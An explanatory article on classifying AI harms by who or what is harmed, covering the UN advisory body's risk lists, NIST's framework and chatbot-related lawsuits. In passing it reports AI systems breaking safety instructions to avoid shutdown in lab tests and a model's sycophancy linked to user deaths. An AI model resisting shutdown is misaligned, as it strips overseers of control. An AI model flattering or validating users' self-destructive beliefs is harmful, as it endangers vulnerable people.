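# Harms from AI to individuals, groups, society and ecosystems: sorting AI risks by who or what is harmed

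## Three ways to sort the harms AI can do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people, organisations, whole societies and the natural environment. Governments, companies and researchers keep long lists of these harms in the hope of preventing them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. It classified them with the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue that merges 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

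Thousands of separate entries are too many to act on, so people group them. A taxonomy sorts risks or harms into categories by a stated rule. The rule can be based on who or what is harmed, how the harm comes about, or how bad it is. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General sorted risks by who or what is harmed in a list it drew up in 2023 and revised in 2024.

The choice of sorting rule matters because the same event can fall into different categories under different rules. Disaster planners have this problem with tsunamis. A tsunami set off by an undersea earthquake is geological by origin but strikes the coast as water. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) says in its official *Definition* of a hazard that tsunamis are difficult to categorise.

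### Harm, risk and hazard

Most definitions of harm start from the idea of an interest. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg explains that a person has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Nearly everyone has an interest in health and in having enough money to live on, and a person who has set her heart on finishing a book has an interest in finishing it. A passing wish does not count, and neither does a football fan's desire to see the team win if he has placed no bet. For Feinberg, harm happens when someone invades an interest by thwarting it. Because a person must do the thwarting, an earthquake causes harm in the everyday sense but not in the legal sense he wanted to define.

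Feinberg later narrowed this to a wrongful setback to an interest, and some writers on AI have adopted the narrower version. Smuha (2021), for example, uses it in *Beyond the individual* to distinguish harm to individuals, collectives and society, and adds that breaching a right counts as harm even without physical injury.

On a simpler account, which leaves out wrongfulness, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Philosophers call such accounts counterfactual because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Feinberg used this comparison too, but he also required the person who does the harm to have acted with intent, recklessness or negligence, without excuse or justification, and in violation of the victim's rights. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues that those further conditions belong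 to blame and legal liability, and that an act that damages another person's interests harms her whether or not anyone was at fault.

The counterfactual comparison has well-known problems. Perry discusses a court case in which two separate fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The owner is no worse off than he would have been without the first fire, so the test implies, oddly, that whoever lit it did him no harm. In another standard example, a careless taxi driver breaks a passenger's leg, and the passenger misses a plane that then crashes. Perry proposes comparing the victim's condition with what it was before the event instead. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a new paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, who calls these accounts dominant and argues that they fail in most ordinary cases, where there is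 no fact about whether the victim would have been better off.

For AI, the argument about fault matters more in practice than the one about fires. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a tumour even though its developer and the hospital took every reasonable precaution. The patient has suffered a serious loss, but it is hard to say who wronged her. The bodies that record AI incidents generally count such cases. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) contains the definition now used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Only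 the item on rights requires that anyone broke a rule. The wide sense of harm, any setback to an interest, therefore fits the records better. Whether the setback was also wrongful is a separate question that is important for deciding who should pay.

Risk is possible harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, measures it by combining the likelihood of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. If we multiply the two, a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million are equal risks, each with an expected loss of $1,000. Many people would still want to treat them differently, which is one reason to keep magnitude as a separate category.

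A hazard is a source of possible harm: in UNDRR's wording, a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a guide to disaster risk, gives the relation as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A flood on an uninhabited plain is a hazard with nobody exposed to it, so the risk to people is zero. In looser use, "vulnerability" covers both how exposed someone is to a hazard and how badly it would hurt them. The OECD defines "AI hazard" more narrowly, as an event or circumstance that could plausibly have led to an incident or still could, which includes near misses.

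### One fraud under three rules

Townhall's *Scammers Can Use Your Loved One's Voice to Extort You for Cash* (2026) describes a scam against David Hutton, an elderly man in Bedford, New Hampshire. A caller posing as a lawyer told him that his son had been in a serious fight in Boston. Then a computer-made copy of his son's voice begged for bail money. Hutton gave $15,000 in cash to a courier who came to the door. Software can now copy a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, and CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise* reports that criminals often take the recording from social media.

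If we sort the fraud by who suffered, it is harm to an individual. Hutton's son was arguably harmed too, since the fraudsters used his voice, but he is also an individual. The person, group, society or system that suffers a harm is its target, and the kind of target is its level. If we sort by pathway, the route from system to harm, the fraud is misuse, because the software did what its users wanted and they wanted to steal. If we sort by severity, meaning how bad the harm is for whoever suffers it, the fraud is a painful financial loss with no injury or death. It is at least an incident on the OECD's ladder of hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Whether it is a serious incident depends on whether $15,000 is "serious harm to property", and Perset and Aranda leave that threshold to each country.

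All of these labels can apply to the same harm, and knowing one does not determine the others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baltimore-area school where a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The level is the same as in Hutton's case, but the pathway is a malfunction, and the student lost liberty rather than money.

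Harms can be sorted by more than these three questions. Perset and Aranda found eleven dimensions of harm across more than 30 frameworks and laws, including whether the harm is reversible, whether it recurs, and its type (physical, financial, psychological and so on). Type is most often used as a main heading. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 incidents by who, what and how, where "what" mostly means the type of harm.

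The OECD's reporting form has separate fields for how the AI system was involved, the type of harm and who was affected. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, cut 88 candidate items down to 29, of which seven are compulsory. The compulsory fields include the AI system's involvement, the severity of the harm and its type. The field for affected stakeholders is optional, so a complete report can leave out who was harmed.

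### What "scale" runs together

People often call a harm large-scale, which can mean that it affected a large kind of target, such as a society (level), that it affected many targets (extent), or that it hurt each target badly (severity).

FBI figures on AI-related fraud show how extent and severity can differ. Townhall reports 22,364 complaints and about $893 million in losses, and The Straits Times' *‘20 minutes of terror’* gives the same total for 2025. The average loss was roughly $40,000 per complaint, more than Hutton lost. If the same $893 million were taken from a million people at $893 each, the extent would be about 45 times greater, but the harm to each victim would be less severe, a bad month rather than a possible loss of life savings.

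If a million people each lose money to fraud, the individual harm is extensive, but the number of victims alone does not make it societal harm. The fraud would also have to damage something the whole society shares, for instance if even people whom no fraudster had called could no longer trust any voice on the telephone. That may well happen, but showing it requires evidence other than a count of victims. Conversely, faked calls that swung one national election would be societal harm even though they had a single target, the society itself.

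The mix-up is common even among specialists. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD post about the 2024 definitions, puts both who suffers and how far the harm spreads under one heading, "scope and scale", although the paper it introduces lists type of harmed entity, geographic scale and severity separately. Li and colleagues built a similar mixture into their data. When an incident involved more than two types of harm, their coders kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the scale of the harmed party. A harm to society was therefore more likely to be kept than an otherwise equally severe harm to one person. The rule is defensible for setting priorities, but their counts of who suffers partly reflect a prior decision about which victims matter most.

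### Four tests of a taxonomy

Categories are easy to invent but harder to evaluate. It helps to ask whether a taxonomy covers every harm, whether its categories overlap, whether different people using it classify harms the same way, and whether it helps people decide what to do.

Coverage is the easiest criterion to fake, because anything can be put in a category called "other". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A better check is to let categories emerge from the material and see whether the fixed list missed any. *The AI Risk Observatory (2026)* did this for a ten-category list of the risks that companies mention in annual reports. A language model labelled 100 mentions without seeing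 the list, and every major theme that emerged was already on it. But four of the ten categories, including environmental impact and national security, never appeared in the sample, so the check provides no evidence for them. The check also used only passages that human annotators had already marked as AI risks, so it could not catch risks they had overlooked. Li and colleagues note that incident databases record single events and rarely include harms that build up over years.

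Categories of harm are hard to keep from overlapping. Under the OECD's definition, a copyright violation can count as a breach of rights, harm to property, or both. Election interference can fall under critical infrastructure in one country and harm to communities in another. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether any incident taxonomy can cover every case without overlap and still be detailed enough to be informative. Overlap isn't a problem when describing an incident, since it can be given two labels, but anyone counting incidents has to decide whether to count that one twice.

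To test agreement, researchers have two coders label the same cases independently. Raw agreement flatters them, because they would sometimes match by luck, so a common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

If coders agree on 80% of cases when chance alone would produce 50% agreement, they score 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, is interpreted in much the same way. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

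Jiao and colleagues tested their coding of 1,331 incidents involving children on a random 150. Agreement between coders (alpha) was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. Kappa, another measure of agreement, was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking cases where the harm was unconfirmed and the coders assumed a plausible worst case. Coders disagreed most over boundaries such as the one between improper and malicious use. Allmendinger and colleagues, who used two language models as coders, got kappas of 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, 0.76 to 0.83 for who suffered, and 0.73 to 0.80 for where in the system or its surroundings the harm arose. In both studies, coders agreed more on what the harm was than on where it came from, and in the second, agreement on who suffered fell in between. The second study's figures probably overstate the reliability of the categories somewhat,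 because both models came from Anthropic and similar models can agree on the same mistake. A human coder checked 100 incidents and agreed closely with the main model (0.92), but that score pools all the labels and doesn't show how closely they agreed on victims.

The three ways of sorting help with different decisions. For a fraud like Hutton's, the level helps to identify whom to warn and compensate; CNN, for instance, passes on the advice that families agree on a secret code word. The pathway directs attention to the makers of cloning software and what they let strangers do with a voice. Severity helps to decide what to deal with first, and the law sometimes sets notification deadlines according to it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires notification within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen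 days for other serious incidents.

A taxonomy that does well on one of these tests often does worse on another. Broad categories leave fewer gaps and borderline cases, but they can hide what the reader wanted to know. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of AI harm they later caused. Under the repository's 24 narrow categories, the company had not disclosed the type of harm involved, either before or after the incident, in 50% of 1,901 incidents. That figure fell to 42% under the repository's seven broad domains, and to 26% when any mention of AI harm counted as a warning.

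## The United Nations list of who is at risk

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence and asked it how the world should govern the technology. To answer, the body had to describe what could go wrong, and its list of AI risks came from that work. According to the UN, its 39 members came from 33 countries, were picked from more than 2,000 nominations, and served in a personal capacity, not for their governments or employers.

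The body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after its appointment, and the UN (2023) invited comments until the end of March. The final report followed in September 2024. It represents a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point. Each report contains a box that sorts AI risks by who or what they threaten, and the two boxes differ considerably even though the reports came out only nine months apart.

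### From causes to victims

The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) begins with the technical limits of AI systems rather than with victims. These limits include bias and hallucinations (false statements that language models present as fact). The report then covers misuse, including deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) and hostile information campaigns. It also covers problems that arise between people and machines without anyone intending harm. A person may trust a system too much, or lose skills she no longer practises. Across a whole society, large numbers of workers may be displaced, or family life may change as software mediates more of people's dealings with each other.

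All of these are pathways. A separate paragraph of the interim report covers "larger safety issues" and where to draw red lines, which is closer to sorting by severity. It discusses autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and real-time biometric surveillance by police. It also includes the concern that AI could become impossible to control or contain and might threaten humanity's existence.

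The body then chose to sort risks by vulnerability. It called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand" because AI and its uses change so fast, and thought it more useful to start from "vulnerable communities and the commons". The commons are things that many people share and depend on, such as the atmosphere or a reliable supply of news.

If possible victims change more slowly than the technology does, a list organised around victims should go out of date more slowly than a list of hazards. This argument is sensible, though the body left half of it unstated. A catalogue of hazards from 2015 would have had little on cloned voices or chatbots that pose as friends, but the interests those tools can damage, such as savings, health and trust, all existed then. The argument only works if the entries really are victims and their interests, which is true of only some entries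 in the body's first attempt, Box 3 of the interim report.

### Six headings in December 2023

Box 3 has 30 entries under six headings. The five under "Individuals" are the best built. Most pair an interest with technologies that could set it back:

- Human dignity, value and agency: manipulation, deception, criminal sentencing, and nudging, which means steering people's choices through the way options are presented.
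- Life, safety and security: autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, and the interaction of AI with defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Physical and mental integrity, health and safety: medical diagnostics, nudging again, and neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity.
- Other human rights: the right to a fair trial (software that predicts reoffending), the presumption of innocence (predictive policing), freedom of expression (nudging for a third time) and privacy (biometric recognition).
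- Life opportunities: education, jobs and financial stability.

A court that is thinking of buying software to predict reoffending could look it up here and find which right is at stake.

The "Groups" category is weaker. Its entries are discrimination against sub-groups, the isolation or marginalisation of a group, the functioning of a community, social equality, and "children, elderly, people with disabilities". The entries on discrimination and social equality overlap, since both describe unfair treatment of groups and specifically mention gender. The last entry lists only people, without an interest or a technology. Although the box is about vulnerability, this is the only entry that identifies anyone as especially vulnerable.

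"Society" has seven entries: international and national security, democracy, information integrity, the rule of law, a second security entry for military and policing uses, cultural diversity and human relationships, and social cohesion. The examples include elections, the judiciary, "fake friends" and filter bubbles (feeds that show people mostly what they already agree with).

Under "Economy", the box lists power concentration, technological dependency, unequal economic opportunity, the distribution of resources, and the under- or overuse of AI. Overuse includes techno-solutionism, the habit of using technology to try to fix social or political problems. Several of these are conditions rather than harms. For example, dependence on a foreign cloud provider hurts nobody until the provider raises its prices or withdraws the service.

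The heading "(Eco)systems" covers the stability of financial systems, critical infrastructure, and strain on the environment, climate and natural resources. The brackets let one word refer to both human-made and natural systems, an ambiguity that a later section examines.

The last item in the box is "Values and norms", which covers ethical, moral, social and cultural values and legal norms. The box gives no examples of these and no distinction between ethical and moral values. It is hard to see what harm to a moral value would be, apart from harm to the people who hold it or rely on others to hold it.

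### Four headings in September 2024

In the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the list became Box 4, with 21 entries under four headings: individuals, politics and society, economy, and environment. The table shows where the main subjects went.

| Subject | Heading in Box 3 (2023) | Heading in Box 4 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity, health, rights, life opportunities | Individuals | Individuals |
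| Discrimination against groups | Groups | Politics and society |
| Children, older people, people with disabilities | Groups | Politics and society |
| Functioning of a community | Groups | No entry |
| Elections, information, courts, security | Society | Politics and society |
| Values and norms | Values and norms | Politics and society |
| Power concentration, dependency | Economy | Economy |
| Financial stability, critical infrastructure | (Eco)systems | Economy |
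| Intellectual property | No entry | Economy |
| Natural resources | (Eco)systems | Environment |

The text around Box 4 gives no reason for the moves. Very little dropped out of the list. Mostly the same subjects changed level.

In December 2023 the UN body classed power grid failure as harm to a system, along with pollution of a river. By September 2024 it had reclassified grid failure as harm to the economy, listed between intellectual property and the overuse of AI. Both classifications are defensible, and a blackout that stops a hospital's ventilators harms patients under either one.

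Losing the "Groups" heading matters more. If a company's recruitment software marks down women, it harms the women who apply, while the men who get the jobs may gain. Filing this under "Politics and society", alongside elections and border control, makes it easy to treat as a problem for the public at large, even though it harms some people and not others. The body did keep the entry on discrimination nearly intact when moving it, though, and also added discrimination to the entry on individual dignity in Box 4. Perhaps the drafters thought that harm to a group always comes down to harm to its members or harm to society, a view examined in the next section.

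Of the six original headings, "Individuals" and "Economy" kept their names and most of their contents, though "Economy" also took in finance, infrastructure and intellectual property. The natural environment, which had shared a heading with finance, got its own. So the levels seem clear at the two ends, where one can point to a person or a river. They are much less clear in the middle, because groups, societies and economies consist of the same people counted in different ways.

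Some of the smaller edits also changed the substance. Under "Life opportunities", housing replaced financial stability. The body added loneliness, surveillance and AI-assisted targeting as examples, and it added intellectual property after holding a consultation on it in April 2024. The environmental entry changed from "strain" on the environment, climate and natural resources to excessive consumption of energy, water and materials, and the word "climate" no longer appears in the box. Consumption causes damage, but the new wording leaves out the damage itself. A data centre running on coal power and one running on wind power might consume the same amount of electricity, and the entry would not distinguish them.

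### From "what" to "who" and "where"

The final report argues more fully for starting with victims. The UN AI Advisory Body wrote that managing risk takes more than listing or ranking risks. A label such as "risk to safety" describes what might go wrong but not whose safety is in question. Because the same risk affects people and societies differently, policymakers should ask who is at risk, where they are, and who should be accountable in each case.

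Some of the clearest evidence that the same technology affects people differently comes from a scientific panel that the advisory body recommended and the General Assembly created in 2025. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes machine translation of medical text in Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translations have turned smallpox into syphilis, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. In a list of hazards, these errors would fall under "inaccurate output", together with a chatbot getting a restaurant's opening hours wrong. Asking who is harmed and where shows that a Tigrinya-speaking patient faces a danger that an English-speaking patient with the same app mostly does not.

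Findings on work also vary. The panel cites research in which relative employment fell by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The studies differ in more than location, so the comparison is rough. But a government that relied on only one of these findings could easily prepare for the wrong problem.

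The inference from who is harmed to who is accountable is weaker. Knowing that the victim is a patient in northern Ethiopia does not establish whether the translation company, the clinic or the health ministry should answer for the mistake. That depends on the pathway, meaning who did what. The body promised a shift towards "who", "where" and who is accountable, but the entries in Box 4 cover only "who" and name no place or responsible party.

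The body illustrated the approach with one group, children, using proposals from a consultation in April 2024. It noted that children generate a third of the data and will grow up in an economy full of AI. It asked governments to treat them as priority stakeholders with a right to develop free from the addictive effects of technology and a right to disengage from it. It wanted research into how AI affects their social, cognitive and emotional development over time, a ban on using them as subjects for AI experiments, strict data protection, and content in more languages. It also called for mandatory child impact assessments of AI systems and for children to have a say in design.

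This is the best example of the method's value, because someone who started from hazards such as bias, hallucination or deepfakes would probably not have arrived at a right to disengage, or at the idea of assessing a product separately for its effects on ten-year-olds. Accountability is again the weak spot. The body wrote that businesses and schools should address children's needs, but in most of its proposals it didn't specify which of them has to do what, or what happens if they fail to.

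### What 348 experts worried about

For the final report, the UN office that supported the body ran a poll called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated how concerned they were, on a five-point scale, that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. About 71% were concerned or very concerned overall. They also rated 14 specific areas, and the UN AI Advisory Body highlighted six of them:

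| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |

At least half of the experts expressed that much concern in all but two areas. Those two involved AI systems doing things nobody intended, either alone or by interacting with each other.

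The office drew up the invitation list from its own and the body's networks, including people who had taken part in the body's consultations, and then invited others whom early respondents recommended. The sample was therefore not random, although the body described it as strong and globally balanced. The description of the method doesn't give the number of invitations, so the response rate can't be calculated. Half of the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, including 72 Americans. Only 63 were from the Asia-Pacific region, which has more than half of the world's people. The split between men and women was more even, at 191 to 155. The results are a reasonable guide to what people in the UN's networks were worried about in the spring of 2024, but the percentages don't support much broader conclusions.

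Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas. The largest gap was over human rights violations, where women averaged 4.12 out of 5 and men 3.49. Experts from outside the Western group were more worried than those inside it about AI giving inaccurate information in critical fields such as medicine (3.88 against 3.53), which fits the Tigrinya example. The body concluded that a narrower set of people would have drawn up a different agenda, and these differences support that conclusion.

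According to a footnote, the 14 areas are built on the categories in Box 4, but they resemble those categories only slightly. Six of the 14 are pathways, defined by who uses the AI and whether anyone intended the result. Four of these cover deliberate use by states in war, by states against individuals, by companies and by non-state actors, and the other two cover kinds of unintended behaviour. When the office had to write questions that experts could answer, it often organised them around causes, even though the body had argued for starting with victims.

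Only one question was directly about victims. The experts could write in which individuals, groups, societies or systems they were particularly concerned about, and 188 gave a meaningful answer. Staff tagged the answers with keywords. The global South, a loose term for poorer countries, came up in 46 answers and marginalised communities in 43, about a quarter each. Children, women, young people, creative workers and people whose jobs could be automated also came up often. At least two respondents wrote "everyone".

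These groups overlap heavily. A young woman in rural Kenya belongs to at least five of the categories in the tally, so the counts can't show which group is worst off. The experts most often named a set of countries as the target, but Box 4 has no entry for countries or regions. Its closest entries are technological dependency and unequal economic opportunity, both under "Economy".

The poll also doesn't rank harms by how bad they are. An expert who thought AI's energy use was already a disaster, but would not get worse by late 2025, should have answered "not concerned". A 2025 Delphi survey of experts, covered later under severity, addresses how bad the harms are more directly.

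The 18 months ended in November 2025, and the areas that worried the experts least have since become prominent. In 2026 the UN panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. It added that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Of the experts who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six had expected agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on AI risk by 2025.

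### Where the boxes fail

Autonomous weapons appear under individuals and again under society in both boxes. The repetition is partly justified, though it looks careless, because the same weapons can cause different harms. A weapon that kills the wrong person harms that person, and one that makes it easier to start a war harms international security even before anyone fires it. But the boxes give hazards as examples of harms and don't explain how to classify a real case. A reader recording an incident with an autonomous weapon would find at least two suitable entries and not know whether to use one or all of them.

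Simpler cases have the same problem. David Hutton, the elderly man from the previous section, lost $15,000 in a telephone scam that used a copy of his son's voice. His case could go under three entries across two headings: individual dignity (deception), the differential impact on older people, or information integrity (deepfakes). His financial loss fitted best under "financial stability", which the body removed from the individual level in the final version.

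The entry "underuse of AI" has the opposite defect, since it names no victim. The interim report described underuse as "missed uses", such as withholding AI from education out of caution when hundreds of millions of students lack decent teaching materials. On the definitions in the previous section, whether those students are harmed depends on the comparison, because they are worse off than they would be with a good AI tutor but no worse off than they were last year. The box lists underuse as a risk to the economy without settling that question.

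The entries in both boxes are in no order of importance. "Fake friends" and elections are examples at the same level, and the environment has one entry while politics and society have nine. Readers could easily mistake the number of entries for a measure of importance. The body deliberately left out a ranking, since it had said that managing risk must go beyond prioritising. But a minister with a small budget has to prioritise, and the boxes provide no basis for doing so.

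The most striking omission from Boxes 3 and 4 is AI that people cannot control. The interim report discusses this risk, including the possibility that it threatens humanity's existence, in the paragraph just before the one that introduces Box 3. The Pulse Check then included a question about loss of human control over autonomous agents, but Box 4 still omits it. Box 4 lists "loss of human autonomy" under individual dignity, where it most naturally refers to people losing the ability to make their own choices.

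It isn't clear from the published text why the list leaves out loss of control. The reason may be that the list sorts risks by who is harmed, and loss of control is a cause. But the list gives other causes as examples, from predictive policing to deepfakes, so it could have included this one too. Another possible reason is that the list has no heading for humanity as a whole, the obvious victim. The members may also have disagreed, since the interim report mentions debate over "whether and how to assess such threats".

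The body's answer to such complaints is that it never meant the list to be complete. It called Box 3 an initial categorisation and Box 4 part of an "open-ended framework", and it expected different regions to adapt their risk management to their own experience. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint that entries are missing, because they can be added later. It is a weaker reply to the other complaints, because new entries won't stop existing ones from overlapping or identify who is harmed by underuse. And because the list is open-ended, a company that has worked through all 21 entries still cannot conclude that it has covered the people its product might hurt.

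"Target-based" would have been a more accurate label for Box 4 than one that refers to vulnerability. Vulnerability differs from person to person, but most of the box lists interests that nearly everyone has, such as health, privacy and a fair trial. Only the entry on children, older people, people with disabilities and "vulnerable groups" deals with some people being easier to hurt than others. The body's work on children comes closer to a study of vulnerability than the box does.

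### The American framework and its revision

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, sorted AI harms by who or what they affect before the advisory body did. It divides potential benefits and harms into those for people, for organisations, and for systems or ecosystems. The people category covers individuals, communities and society.

The biggest difference is NIST's middle category, harm to organisations. If an attacker steals a hospital's records through an AI tool, the hospital suffers financial and reputational harm, separate from the harm to its patients. NIST's framework covers the harm to the hospital, but the UN boxes don't, except where Box 4 mentions the stability of institutions. This difference is largely due to the intended readers. The UN body was writing for governments, whereas NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) presents the framework as a voluntary resource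 for organisations that build or use AI, which want to know what could happen to them.

NIST also uses its categories more narrowly, as a reminder of who could get hurt, including communities that never use the system. In a separate step, an organisation estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and deals with the highest risks first. Where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks. This avoids the UN list's trouble with ranking, because the ranking is based on these estimates and not on the categories. The drawback is that each organisation decides for itself how much risk to accept, and the people who bear the risk may have no say.

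In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. In 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described the 2023 version as being revised. In April 2026 NIST added a concept note for a companion guide on AI in critical infrastructure.

The instruction targets harms at three of the UN's levels. Misinformation is a harm to society, diversity and inclusion concern harm to groups, and climate change is harm to the environment. Harms to individuals and organisations are untouched. An editor could follow the instruction fully and keep all three of NIST's headings, so the framework would look much the same, but the companies that use it would get fewer prompts to think about anyone beyond themselves and their customers. Misinformation was also the topic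 that worried the UN's experts most, and discrimination worried two-thirds of them. Which victims a framework includes depends partly on who is in government, and that is true of the UN's list as well as the American one.

### The scientific panel's domains

The UN's own next assessment did not use the boxes. According to the UN (2026), the 40 members of the scientific panel released their Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027. They arranged their findings in seven domains:

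- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

A domain here is a field of study or policy. Some of the titles refer to a victim (child safety) and others to a cause or an activity (security, governance), so the list differs from both the UN's earlier scheme and the International AI Safety Report's sorting by cause, which a later section describes. The domains probably follow the writers' disciplines, which is convenient for a panel that assesses evidence, since economists have evidence about economies and security researchers have evidence about attacks.

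The panel's report gives a prominent place to loss of control, which neither box listed. It omits autonomous weapons, which both boxes listed more than once, because the General Assembly confined the panel to non-military matters. That restriction would have excluded military uses of AI under any set of headings, although three-quarters of the Pulse Check's experts had been concerned about states using AI in armed conflict.

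The panel's report spreads its findings about particular groups of people across several topics. It covers deepfakes that target women under human rights and democracy, speakers of neglected languages under cultural flourishing, and young workers under economics. Findings about the global South appear in several places. Someone who wants to know how AI is affecting women in poor countries has to read most of the report and piece the answer together. The advisory body's approach was meant to make that unnecessary, but the panel's report offers far more evidence than the advisory body's box of 21 entries.

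The panel also describes the path from individual encounters with AI to outcomes for society, such as weaker social cohesion, as poorly understood. This gap affects any scheme that sorts risks by level. In one laboratory experiment cited in the UN report, a chatbot tuned for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The experiment measured the effect on individuals, not whether millions of such conversations would damage an election. The panel says that existing research offers snapshots like this one but doesn't show the cumulative effect. Box 4 lists manipulation under individuals and elections under politics and society, but doesn't connect them.

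In December 2023 the advisory body promised to develop Box 3 into a risk assessment framework, which would require estimating the risk to each kind of victim and setting a rule for how to respond. The final report instead offers Box 4 as a possible foundation for "dynamic risk management", without estimates or a rule. The panel cites that report for the view that the UN is the right forum for global AI risks, but does not build on its categories. The framework therefore does not appear to exist. The panel does plan a series of shorter briefs before its full report, and the first three topics it names include the environment and child safety.

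## Harm to individuals and harm to groups

Individual harm is a setback to the interests of a particular person whom others could identify with the right records. Smuha describes this harm as falling on an identifiable individual, and most injury law makes the same assumption. A person who has lost money, health or liberty can tell a court or regulator what happened, when, and who did it. Investigators can then trace the injury to its cause. Incident databases rely on the same steps, since a journalist usually needs a victim, a family or a police file before there is a story to record.

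Smuha points out that EU law on AI mostly leaves individuals to challenge harmful practices, and that they can usually do so only by showing a breach of their own rights or damage to their own interests. This approach works for an injury such as a broken leg, but much less well for a lost chance. Harms from chatbots already strain it, even though the victims can be identified.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

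Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents sued the company that August. They allege that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. More families then sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead in five early claims as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The ages come from the plaintiffs' own motion, but they show that the problem is not limited to children.

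In February 2026 a California court put 12 of the cases under one judge in San Francisco. The suits concern GPT-4o, a model that critics considered far too agreeable and that OpenAI removed from its consumer app the same month. This fault is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to reinforce what users already believe, true or not. The UN scientific panel links sycophancy to several severe mental-health incidents, including documented deaths.

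The pace of new lawsuits increased in the autumn. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new complaints in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The table lists the latest steps in the main cases.

| Case | Alleged harm | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled before any ruling on the merits |
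| Raine v. OpenAI and related cases | Suicides, delusions, a killing | Under one San Francisco judge since February 2026 |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg v. OpenAI | Suicide of a man who had killed his mother | Federal judge let it proceed in April 2026 |
| Three suits over the Florida State University shooting | Two people shot dead in 2025 | OpenAI asked for dismissal in October 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Eight people shot dead in British Columbia | Judge ordered most chat logs made public on 3 December 2026 |
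| Suits by ten US states | Misleading the public about safety, endangering children | Filed between June and November 2026 |

In January, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle several suits by teenagers' families (Khaleej Times, *Google sued after 13-year-old allegedly used AI search to plan suicide, funeral*, 2026). Settlements compensate families but leave the legal questions open. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted in mid-October that the states had not proved their allegations in court.

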